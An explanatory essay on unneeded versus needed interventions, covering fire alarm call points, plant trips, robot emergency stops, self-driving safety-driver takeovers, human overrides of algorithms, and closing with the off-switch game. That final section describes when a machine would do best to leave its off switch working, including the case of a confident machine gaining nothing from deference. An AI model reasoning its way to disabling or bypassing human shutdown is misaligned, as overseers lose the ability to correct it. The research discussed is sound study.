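Keys restrict access the most. *The causes of false fire alarms in buildings* (Chagger and Smith, 2014) describes a mental hospital where patients set off the call points because the alarm opened the doors. The hospital switched to call points that staff operate with a key. This presumably stopped the misuse, but a patient who discovers a fire now has to find a member of staff first. At other premises, people were using call points to summon the warden, so the call points were replaced with smoke detectors. Both changes would look like improvements if judged only by the number of false alarms, even if they delayed the alarm in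 a later fire.

### How many false alarms come from call points

Both papers come from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British research organisation. In the first, Chagger and Smith reviewed 699 alarm activations in the buildings of King's College London between 2010 and 2013. After excluding real fires and cases with too little information, they had 432 left. People had knocked a call point by accident in 27 of these, set one off maliciously in 17, and mistaken one for a door release button in 12.

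For the second, a fire alarm specialist with over 40 years' experience went out with crews in the Glasgow area and filled in a 124-question form for each of 65 false alarms. Crews also completed a shorter new form at every false alarm they attended. The table compares these results with the fire service's older records and with English figures from The Big Red Guide and AOL's *Firefighters called to more than 230,000 false alarms in the last year* (2019).

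| Records | False alarms | Linked to call points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London, 2010–13 | 432 | 56 | 13.0% |
| Scottish fire service, older records, 2014 | 6,600 | 840 | 12.7% |
| Scottish fire service, new form, December 2014 to March 2015 | 1,908 | About 204 | 10.7% |
| England, 2018/19 | 231,067 | 3,139 malicious, plus some of 14,606 accidental | 1.4% to 7.7% |

The 204 is the sum of four of the crews' categories, and some of the accidental activations it includes may have involved other equipment. Crews also recorded 699 alarms as "unknown" or "fault", and excluding those raises the share to about 17%. The English share is lower partly because its total includes false alarms in homes and mistaken phone calls, which don't involve call points. It also leaves out people who pressed a call point in good faith.

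More recent English statistics can't settle the matter because they split call-point alarms across all three main false-alarm categories. Watts (2022), in *Trends in fire false alarms and fire false alarm policies*, gives the example of a shopper who breaks the glass after seeing what looks like smoke, which counts as "good intent". Breaking it knowing there is no fire counts as "malicious", and knocking it accidentally counts as "apparatus". The housing ministry (MHCLG)'s *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026) gives 169,717 apparatus alarms, 75,941 good-intent alarms and 5,821 malicious ones. The total rose slightly to 255,047 in the year to March 2026, according to News on the Block's *Over 56,000 emergency callouts for false alarms in purpose-built flats*.

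Few of the call-point alarms in the BRE studies came from people who thought there was a fire. In Scotland, crews attributed 16 of the 204 to someone smelling burning. At King's, no such category appears among the 30 most common causes. Some cases may be recorded under other causes, such as burnt toast, but most of these false alarms seem to have come from knocks, pranks and attempts to open a door. Preventing them should therefore block few needed alarms.

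Yearly figures from Essex County Fire and Rescue Service also suggest that these alarms depend on who is in the building. Malicious activations fell from 111 in 2019/20 to 45 in 2020/21, when the pandemic kept many public buildings closed, and returned to 109 the next year. Accidental and careless activations fell less in 2020/21, from 244 to 204. The closures could explain these changes even if people behaved no more responsibly than before.

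These counts include only false alarms, so they don't measure how many call-point alarms were needed. The Glasgow specialist saw four real fires, and a detector raised the alarm in at least three of them.

### Whether covers work

BRE made a desk-based estimate that protective covers could prevent up to 16.7% of false alarms. Chagger and Smith reviewed the recorded causes of the 432 false alarms at King's and judged that covers, with signs and cameras where required, might have prevented 72 of them. They acknowledge that they assumed the measures would work.

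Chagger adds that the fire authority for Buckinghamshire and Milton Keynes had reported fewer false alarms after buildings fitted covers, but gives no figure. Unwanted alarms in that area fell by 45%, from 3,308 in 2005/06 to 1,815 in 2012/13. Much of the fall was probably due to an officer who spent those years contacting the worst-affected premises about causes ranging from toasters to dusty detectors. He kept no electronic record of which remedies lasted, so nobody can isolate the effect of the covers.

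The Scottish fire service was arranging to supply covers to premises with many call-point alarms. Targeting these premises is a sensible use of money, but it makes a before-and-after comparison misleading, because sites with unusually many alarms in one year tend to have fewer the next, even without covers. Fitting covers at a randomly chosen half of the sites first would have avoided this problem.

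Even so, the case for covers in busy corridors is fairly strong. Covers are cheap, and Chagger and Smith estimate that a false alarm costs about £3,200 on average, nearly all of it in lost work. That figure is rough, since they divided an estimated national cost of £1 billion by 312,000 false alarms. Covers also help with people mistaking a call point for a door button, though clear signs on the green door releases might help as much.

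### Pressing the alarm at the first smell of smoke

NHS Scotland's policy was for staff to press a call point if they smelled smoke, without investigating first. Chagger recommends reconsidering the policy because accounts from the field suggested it was adding to false alarms in hospitals.

The figures give little reason to change it. Crews recorded 16 alarms of this kind in four months, under 1% of the total, and some may not have been in hospitals. Suppose an unneeded alarm costs £3,200 and raising the alarm at once in a real hospital fire saves £320,000 on average, counting lives as well as damage. Raising the alarm is then worthwhile if the chance of fire is above 3,200 ÷ 323,200, or about 1%. A smell of smoke on a ward could easily mean a chance that high, and patients who can't walk need as much time as possible to get out. Disrupting a ward may cost more than disrupting an office,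 which would raise the threshold, but the value of the lives at risk is probably higher too.

Offices and lecture halls have more scope for staff to check an alarm before anyone evacuates the building or calls the fire service. King's avoided 23 full evacuations this way in 2011–12. The Glasgow specialist found that someone was available to investigate in 93% of cases, but that only 23% of sites had adequate procedures for false alarms.

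### Plant shutdowns and data centre power buttons

Refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms also shut down unnecessarily, often because of a faulty sensor or valve. The Norwegian reliability researchers Mary Ann Lundteigen and Marvin Rausand distinguish a spurious operation, in which a single component activates without cause, from a spurious trip of the whole safety system and a spurious shutdown of the process. The distinction helps separate manual from automatic causes. If a gas detector gives a false reading and an operator presses the shutdown button in response, the stop is manual but a component caused it, so training the operator to be less hasty would be the wrong remedy.

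Engineers can reduce false trips by making sensors vote. Suppose a detector gives a false reading in 1% of safe periods and misses 10% of real leaks. Three such detectors, failing independently, could be wired so that any two must agree:

- chance of a false trip = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%
- chance of a missed leak = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%

The voting system does better than one detector on both counts. The benefit shrinks if the detectors fail together, for example because steam reaches all three. Some English fire services use a similar rule, which Watts calls a "double knock". They send engines to an automatic alarm only if a second alarm goes off in the building or someone phones to confirm a fire. Applying this to people would mean two workers had to press the button, but the machinery standard requires a single action to be enough.

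A data centre may have an emergency power-off button, which cuts the electricity to a room of servers, including any that run AI systems. It protects technicians from electrocution and firefighters from live equipment. Pressing it also stops every job in the room without saving its work, and staff then have to restart the machines in order. If the button is on the wall by the exit, people could mistake it for the door release, as 12 people did with call points at King's, and here the mistake would probably cost far more than £3,200. That risk favours covering the button and placing it away from the door release, but the extra second a colleague might then need to press it could matter to a technician who is being electrocuted.

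### Switching off the protection

People who are tired of unneeded stops sometimes disable whatever causes them. Machine guards are the best-known case. Many have a switch that halts the machine when someone opens the guard, and a worker who has to clear a jam 20 times a shift can save a lot of time by taping the switch down. In a 2006 survey, the German accident insurers estimated that people bypassed about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. Such surveys depend on people reporting or estimating a forbidden practice, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but bypassing would be rare only if the estimate were far too high.

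The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards, not a replacement for them. When a guard is bypassed, a worker's safety may depend on someone pressing the button in time.

Fire alarms show signs of the same problem. Chagger reports that 28% of the control panels the specialist examined were showing faults and 26% had parts switched off, so up to 54% may not have been working as intended. The buildings had just had a false alarm, so these figures can't be applied to buildings in general. They also don't show that staff switched parts off out of annoyance, since some may have switched off a zone for an hour while they dealt with the false alarm.

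The specialist described embarrassment and panic among staff when an alarm emptied a building, and said that silencing it took priority over finding out which device had caused it. At some sites staff had reset the system before he arrived, so he could not investigate. Chagger also suspects that some people reported a "fault" when they didn't know the cause, for fear of being blamed. These reactions make another false alarm more likely, because nobody has fixed the detector.

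### Stopping a robot that comes too close

Experiments with robots can measure how much people differ in when they stop the same machine, which plant and fire records cannot. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, seated 41 people, mostly from a university, in front of a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall. The robot walked straight towards them from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second, and they clicked a mouse to stop it when it was as close as they found comfortable. Each participant did this eight times, across four robot arm positions and two room widths.

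| Arm position | Forward reach | Average stopping distance | Distance at which 20% had already stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62–66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68–76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76–79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

Stopping distances varied widely around the averages. When the robot's arms were straight out, people stopped it at least 1.10 metres away in about 36% of trials, but let it come much closer in others. People also seem to have disagreed more when the arms were higher. The gap between the average and the last column is about 24 cm with the arms down and 49 cm with them straight out.

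Distances run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so part of the change comes from the length of the arms. Straightening them added 45 cm of reach but only 31 to 36 cm to the average stopping distance, so the typical participant let the robot's hands come closer than its body had. The boundary in the last column moved by 59 cm, more than the added reach. Apparently only the more cautious participants wanted extra room from an outstretched arm.

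Some of the spread comes from reaction time rather than caution. The researchers measured the distance after the robot had fully stopped, and at 0.4 metres per second a half-second delay in clicking brings it 20 cm nearer, so a participant who reacted slowly would seem bold. The researchers also asked about comfort rather than danger, and everyone had to stop the robot eventually, so the experiment gives no rate of unneeded stops. Discomfort did not always lead to an earlier stop. In the narrower room, 36 of the 41 participants felt more hemmed in by the robot, but Gao and colleagues detected no change in where participants stopped it.

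Lowering the robot's arms cuts the share of trials with a stop before 1.10 metres, from 36% to about 8%, so operators can reduce interruptions without making people put up with more.

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which two dancers improvised with a pair of linked robot arms while a team member watched each arm with a hand near its emergency stop. The dancers therefore relied on someone else to press the button, whereas in a laboratory the participant decides when to stop.

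In one session, a robot arm swung down and touched a dancer's back. The person at the emergency stop button was visibly alarmed but did not press it. She said afterwards that she nearly had, but judged that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer called it one of the nicest moments they had had with the robot, so letting it continue appears to have been right.

On another occasion, someone replayed a recording on the wrong robot arm. The dancer beside it was resting on cushions with their prostheses off, and the arm changed direction and moved towards their legs. About two seconds later, with the arm close to the dancer's thigh, the operator pressed the emergency stop and said "sorry". She had worried that she hadn't pressed it properly, and that she would spoil the session if the dancer was enjoying it. The stop was clearly justified, though it may have been precautionary,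 since nobody knows whether the arm would have hit the dancer.

The arms also had an automatic stop, which froze them whenever a dancer pushed them past the manufacturer's limits. This happened often and ended the dance each time. The dancers tried wiggling the arm to feel where the limit was, but had little success and settled for moving more slowly. Benford and colleagues suggest that robots should resist gradually before they freeze, so that a person can feel the stop coming.

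The team also discussed whether a robotics expert or a dance expert should hold the button. A dance expert was probably the better choice when the arm touched the dancer's back, because the operator had to recognise that the risk was deliberate. With the wrong recording, a robotics expert might have noticed sooner that the arm's movement was unplanned.

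## Safety drivers taking over from self-driving cars

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car during testing and takes over if the car seems about to make a mistake. The job is much like standing by a robot's emergency stop button, but a test car records its surroundings in far more detail. Developers can use the recordings to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, a method called counterfactual replay, and estimate how many takeovers were needed.

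### Why test drivers take over early

A disengagement is a change from automated to human driving. The software can start one when it detects a fault, and the driver can start one by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) also uses the term for remotely driven cars, in which a safety driver can override the remote driver at an operations centre.

Disengaging the software doesn't stop the car, so someone must be ready to drive. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.AI test car whose software shut itself off in October 2021, apparently because it treated a harmless rounding error as a fault in the car's location. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The unneeded disengagement caused the accident. When the state reinstated the company's permit,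 it required a safety driver.

An unneeded takeover usually costs little when a driver is in the seat, because the driver can steer past the trouble and switch the automation back on. Suppose this wastes $5 of testing time, while a crash costs $50,000. The driver should then take over whenever the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 10,000. Waiting to be sure is risky because a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres every second.

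Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, say that cautious takeovers make early testing safer than it would be without a driver. They also give an example of a driver cancelling an unneeded stop. The car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the driver can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, and takes over to return to the original speed. This takeover and an emergency stop would each count as one disengagement.

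### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars had driven and when and why their autonomous mode had disengaged. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement only when a failure of the technology was detected or when safety required the driver to take control immediately.

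This wording let companies leave out routine takeovers, such as those at the end of a shift. It also let them decide for themselves which takeovers had been required for safety. For example, a driver might brake because a lorry seems about to pull out, and the lorry then stays put. The takeover was justified, but the company could argue that it wasn't required for safety and leave it out.

The reports also covered only cars under a testing permit. According to the California State Assembly, companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver. Waymo, which also runs a commercial service there, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

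The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, later wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The text of the rule doesn't support this. If the regulator's account differed from its own rule, companies may well have disagreed about what to report.

Published disengagement rates varied widely between companies. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that nine companies recorded 2,578 disengagements in 2016. Waymo had 124 of them in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. Waymo drove over 95% of the total distance, so the other eight companies drove fewer than 34,000 miles combined and averaged at least one disengagement every 14 miles.

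Waymo's technology was probably better, but the disengagement rates can't show by how much. A company that tests new software at busy junctions and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report far more disengagements than one that repeats easy routes with patient drivers, even if their cars are equally good. A company could also improve its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its testing more dangerous.

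None of the 2016 disengagements led to an accident. That could mean the drivers were very good at preventing accidents, or that few of the takeovers were needed.

People used the reports to judge safety anyway. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* argued from them that the cars still needed human drivers. Frequent takeovers are some evidence for that, especially when the software has failed. But to support its argument, the group needed to know how many accidents the drivers had prevented, and the state didn't require companies to estimate that.

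### What the 2026 rules changed

In April 2025, the California DMV proposed expanding these reports by making disengagement data part of applications for driverless testing. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied changes published that December, says that the industry was "collectively opposed" to the expansion. The department agreed to drop the reports altogether. It adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

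Companies must now report system failures, vehicle immobilisations, hard braking and miles driven. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably, and companies report it when a test driver takes over in response. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away.

| Event | Old rule | 2026 rules |
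|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over after a software or hardware failure | Reported | Reported |
| Driver prevents a crash, but the system shows no fault | Reported | Unclear |
| Driver takes over as a precaution, with no system failure | Unclear | Not reported |
| Driver takes over at the end of a shift | Not reported | Not reported |
| Test car brakes hard by itself | Not reported | Reported on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |

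The second row is unclear because software can work as designed and still misjudge a gap in traffic. A company might report the takeover only if it considers the misjudgement degraded performance.

The DMV accepted the companies' argument that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures capture similar situations. That is true when a car detects its own fault, but not when a driver takes over because of a danger the software has missed. The new reports may omit these takeovers completely, although the old ones also measured them poorly.

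Drivers benefit because taking over on a hunch no longer risks worsening a figure that the public treats as a safety score. American reactor operators don't have this protection, since the NRC still counts their manual scrams.

Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start reporting. If that period began on 28 April, it ended on 26 August 2026, so a full year of data will be available in late August 2027 at the earliest.

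### How counterfactual replay works

Schwall and colleagues explain how Waymo replays a takeover:

1. The car records its position, speed, acceleration and sensor readings, along with the movements of other road users before and after the takeover.
2. Engineers remove the driver's action by starting a simulation at the moment of takeover, with the software still in control.
3. They simulate the car's movement over the next few seconds.
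4. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If not, they count no contact.
5. If it does, they simulate how the other person would have reacted to the car and check again.

The last step matters because the other road users were reacting to the human driver, not to the software. In the pedestrian example, the safety driver sped up again, so the car behind had no reason to slow down. If engineers replay the scene with the Waymo car braking but keep the car behind on its recorded path, the two cars collide in the replay, even though the driver behind would probably have braked too.

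In Waymo's models, people react after a delay when something violates their expectations, and their car's brakes and steering limit how they can respond. Waymo calibrated the models with data from real collisions and near misses.

Engineers also have to choose which version of the software to simulate. For its 2019 results, Waymo simulated the version that was in the car at the time of each takeover. It had already used those takeovers to improve later versions, so testing a later version on them would have been misleading.

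### Google's 69 takeovers

In its 2015 disengagement report, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, published early results from replaying driver takeovers in a simulator. Drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times, and the simulations showed that 13 of these takeovers had prevented contact with another object (Fortune, 2016). The software would have been at fault in ten of the 13 cases, and another, reckless driver in the other three.

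By this test, 19% of the takeovers were needed. Two of the 13 contacts would have been with traffic cones, so the share falls to 16% if hitting a cone doesn't count as harm. The other 56 takeovers may still have been sensible, because a driver can't know in advance that the car will miss a pedestrian by a metre, and running a red light is dangerous even if the car doesn't hit anyone.

### Waymo's 6.1 million miles

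Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained drivers in 2019. They added 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
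| Minor injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Serious injury | 0 | 0 |

In 27 of the 29 simulated cases, the driver avoided contact. In the other two, the cars touched, but the replay showed that the contact would have been moderately worse without the takeover. In four cases, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The driver took over each time, but in the simulation the software made the turn and the cars collided.

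In simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. The 29 that did lead to contact were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles.

Google's 69 takeovers were all for safety reasons, while Waymo's total included every disengagement, and only a tiny fraction of those had to do with safety. Waymo's lower share of needed takeovers therefore doesn't show that its drivers were far jumpier than Google's. If 1% of Waymo's 29,000 disengagements were for safety, 10% of the safety takeovers would have been needed. If 0.5% were, 20% would have been needed, about the same as Google's share. The paper doesn't say what percentage of disengagements were for safety.

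The results also give some idea of how many dangers the drivers missed. One of the 18 actual contacts involved a driverless car, which leaves 17 that a driver might have prevented. Even if all 17 were missed takeovers, the drivers would have responded to 29 of 46 dangers, or 63%. The true share was probably much higher, because in 13 of the 17 cases another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, usually while it was stopped or moving slowly. The driver could seldom have done much to prevent this. Neither number includes takeovers needed only to avoid a near miss.

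### How far to trust the verdict

When engineers simulate what would have happened without a takeover, the result can depend on a single guess about another driver. In one Waymo case, a safety driver took over when a car was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the other driver was drunk, ill or exhausted and wouldn't swerve. That is plausible, but if they had assumed the driver would swerve, the takeover would have counted as unneeded.

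A half-second difference in reaction time can also decide whether two cars collide, because a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres in that time. Waymo's models gave each simulated person only one possible response. Schwall and colleagues say that modelling a range of responses would be possible but more complex. The models could then estimate, for example, that a takeover had a 30% chance of preventing a crash, which would describe the uncertainty better than a yes or no.

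The order of the steps probably lowers the count of contacts slightly. Engineers simulate other people's reactions only when the first check shows an overlap, so this step can remove a contact but not add one. The count could therefore miss a crash in which another driver would have swerved into the Waymo car in response to its different path. It could also miss a crash between two other cars, because the paper counts only contacts with Waymo cars.

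*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a newer testing platform that keeps the simulation running after a human takes over. In its example, a car was turning left at a T-junction as another approached from the opposite direction. The safety operator slowed down and let the other car pass. In the simulation, the software braked less and went first, and the other car slowed down for it. The paper treats the takeover as inappropriate.

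That verdict seems too harsh. A car turning left across oncoming traffic normally has to give way, as the operator did. The software's plan worked only because the simulated driver let the car through, and a real driver might not have. The takeover was justified and may have been needed.

Takeovers are harder to replay for researchers outside the companies that build the cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of drivers taking over from driver assistance systems, says that its observations don't establish what would have happened if the system had stayed on. The study also couldn't calculate false alarms per hour, because its data covered selected episodes rather than continuous driving. Researchers studying remote driving can run a car's software again, but can't expect a remote driver to repeat the same decision.

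A developer benefits when the simulation shows no contact, because its software looks better and the safety driver looks overcautious. Waymo wrote the software, employed the drivers' supervisors, built the behaviour models and published the results. It did report 29 contacts that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so the paper isn't purely promotional. But the models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases with different assumptions.

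Engineers could test the method by replaying moments when the driver didn't take over. The simulation would start from the same kind of data, but they could compare its prediction with what actually happened. An outside body could choose the cases so that the company didn't pick only the easy ones.

Driverless cars provide another check on the replays. Cars with safety drivers had 46 actual and simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one every 133,000 miles. At that rate, about half a contact would be expected in the 65,000 driverless miles, and there was one. This is consistent with the replays, but 65,000 miles is far too few to confirm them. Waymo has since driven much further without safety drivers, though its software has also changed.

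### Stopping a robotaxi or a shuttle

Nobody in a robotaxi sits ready to take over. California requires a link that lets passengers talk to remote staff, and a 2024 state law requires companies to let a remote operator immobilise the car. For the passenger, this works more like Toronto's subway alarm than New York's emergency brake, because it brings in someone else to help decide whether to stop.

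People outside the car can also stop it, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis. Better judgement by passengers or remote staff can't prevent this kind of misuse.

A stopped robotaxi can be hard to get moving again. According to the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transport authority wrote in January 2023 that unplanned stops had blocked traffic lanes for minutes to hours. The authority thought the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, since many happened late at night. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars also stopped by themselves on the city's roads because the traffic signals had gone out.

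California's new immobilisation reports should show how often cars get stuck, for how long, and whether they block emergency vehicles, but not how often passengers or remote staff stop a car. A stop doesn't count as an immobilisation if, for example, a passenger requests it because of a strange noise and the car later continues by itself. The company could count such requests and simulate what would have happened without the stop, but the state doesn't require it to publish the results.

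Sudden stops can lead to rear-end collisions. In all 14 actual rear-end collisions in Waymo's data, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. Most of the Waymo cars had good reason to be stopped or slowing, so the collisions don't show that the stops were unneeded. The federal road safety regulator investigated complaints of inappropriate hard braking at Cruise, another robotaxi company, after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. The Cruise cars braked automatically, but a person who brakes just as hard for no reason creates the same risk.

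Unneeded hard braking is a further problem on small shuttles if passengers stand or don't wear seat belts. California's new rules let public bodies and universities run automated shuttles for up to 15 people, including an attendant. Companies must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, about half the force of gravity, if it lasts at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second. Braking that hard could easily throw a standing passenger to the floor. But the rule covers only braking by the software during testing, on roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph. If an attendant on a slow campus road brakes for a nonexistent danger, the stop needn't appear in the braking reports, even if someone falls.

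An attendant or remote operator may also need to keep a vehicle stopped. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Requiring a person to check the scene after a collision before the car moves again would lengthen many harmless stops, but it could have prevented the dragging.

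## When overriding an algorithm helps and when it costs

The best evidence on whether overrides do more good than harm comes from experiments in which a shop chain follows its algorithm in some shops and its staff's overrides in others. The stakes are sales of car parts rather than collisions, but the chain can compare the results directly, whereas developers of self-driving cars have to simulate what the software would have done if the driver had not taken over.

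### Merchants who kept the slow sellers

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with an American retailer of replacement car parts. The company had a tool that recommended removing poorly performing products from particular stores, based on local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of its recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company wanted to know whether they overrode it out of pride or because they had information the tool lacked.

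In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that followed the tool. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

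The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for an algorithm to use, while merchants can ask suppliers how it is selling. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts bought from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see the early demand. Interviews confirmed that merchants and suppliers often talk about this. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly because it didn't vary what the merchants knew. If the pattern held, the company would have done best by accepting overrides for new products only.

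### Overriding the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, overrides helped on average. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that letting merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

The results may differ because merchants replaced the tool's decision in the first experiment, whereas in the second they corrected one of its inputs and left the rest of the calculation to the software. The experiments may also have differed in other ways, so we can't tell from these two alone whether this explains the results.

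The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, according to the study's web appendix, which covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Nearly all the gain from these overrides came from the 20% of products that had earned the most the year before. Among products between the 10th and 40th percentiles of earnings, the overrides seem to have reduced profits.

Even a well-informed merchant can make a forecast worse, because each change brings in some error of the merchant's own. If ε is the error in the algorithm's forecast and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

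var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The last term is negative when merchants' changes tend to offset the algorithm's mistakes. The variance falls only if that term is larger in magnitude than var(η), the noise the changes add. Here the changes added about 2,360 units of variance and removed about 4,130, so the forecasts improved overall. The average squared error fell by more than half for new products but barely changed for established ones.

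*Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward changes usually improved it.

### Counting the mistakes

Few studies count both unneeded and missed overrides. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes one by accounting researchers, again at a car parts retailer, where managers could override a model that chose which parts each store should stock. Managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. The researchers judged that managers likely shouldn't have overridden it in 38% of all decisions, and that in about 10% they kept the model's choice when they could have improved on it.

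| Share of all decisions | Override needed | Override not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrides the model | About 10% | 38% |
| Manager follows the model | About 10% | About 43% |

Only about one override in five was needed, and the managers caught about half of the model's mistakes. They made the right decision 53% of the time, but always following the model would have been right about 80% of the time. The 80% may be too high, because some of the 38% may be overrides in the wrong direction. These percentages also weight every decision equally, whether the product sells well or slowly. If most of the benefit comes from a few products, as in the 2025 experiment, managers could be wrong more often than the model and still make the company more money.

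Some of the mistakes came from pressure by independent store owners, who were wary of spending cash on stock and saw the model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model no more often for these stores than for the company's own, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company stores. These reductions tended to be worse decisions, since the parts would often have sold. This differs from the pooled finding that downward changes usually help, so a company can't judge an override by its direction alone.

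### Screeners with faulty risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that authorities would later remove the child from home or receive another report. A high enough score for removal triggered a "mandatory" flag, which a screener could override only with a supervisor's approval. A fault fed zeros into some of the calculations, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the screeners' decisions with the corrected scores, a study that nobody could ethically have run as an experiment.

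Screeners investigated 66% of the cases flagged as mandatory, but 57% of the flagged cases that the corrected score would not have flagged. They overrode 43% of the wrong flags and fewer than 34% of the right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. Investigating after a wrong flag wasn't necessarily a mistake, because screeners investigated about 45% of all cases and a family with a lower score could still need a visit.

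The screeners did better when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those with a higher corrected score and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the screeners were responding to real risk, and not just agreeing with a formula they couldn't see.

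The screeners could still hear the call and look up the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, but their study can't separate the two effects, so it is uncertain whether staff who had always worked with the score would catch as many errors.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Access to extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in an American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

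These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers had to develop statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes. They found that the better judges were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. Most overrides were bad, but banning them all would lose the good judges' corrections. A court would gain from separating the good judges from the rest, if it had enough cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

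### The off-switch game

The same question arises when engineers design a machine that could prevent people from stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that tries to serve a person would do best to leave its off switch working. In their model, the machine is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U and has only probabilities for its possible values. It can do one of the following:

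- act at once, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (U) or switches the machine off (0).

Without the person, the best the machine can do on average is the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. Now suppose that the person knows U and always chooses well. Waiting then yields every positive value of U and replaces every negative one with 0. The gain from waiting is

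E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never below zero, and is above zero whenever U could be either positive or negative. If the machine would otherwise have acted, the gain comes from the harm the person prevents. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, it comes from the good actions the person lets through.

A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, since the person can't tell it anything new, and it loses if the person might choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

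For a machine whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain with a fallible person:

gain = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the person reverses the machine's best guess. Someone who presses the switch at random has an s of zero, so their interventions can only do harm. But if the machine is uncertain enough, it can benefit from waiting for a person who makes many mistakes, as long as that person responds to the action's real value.

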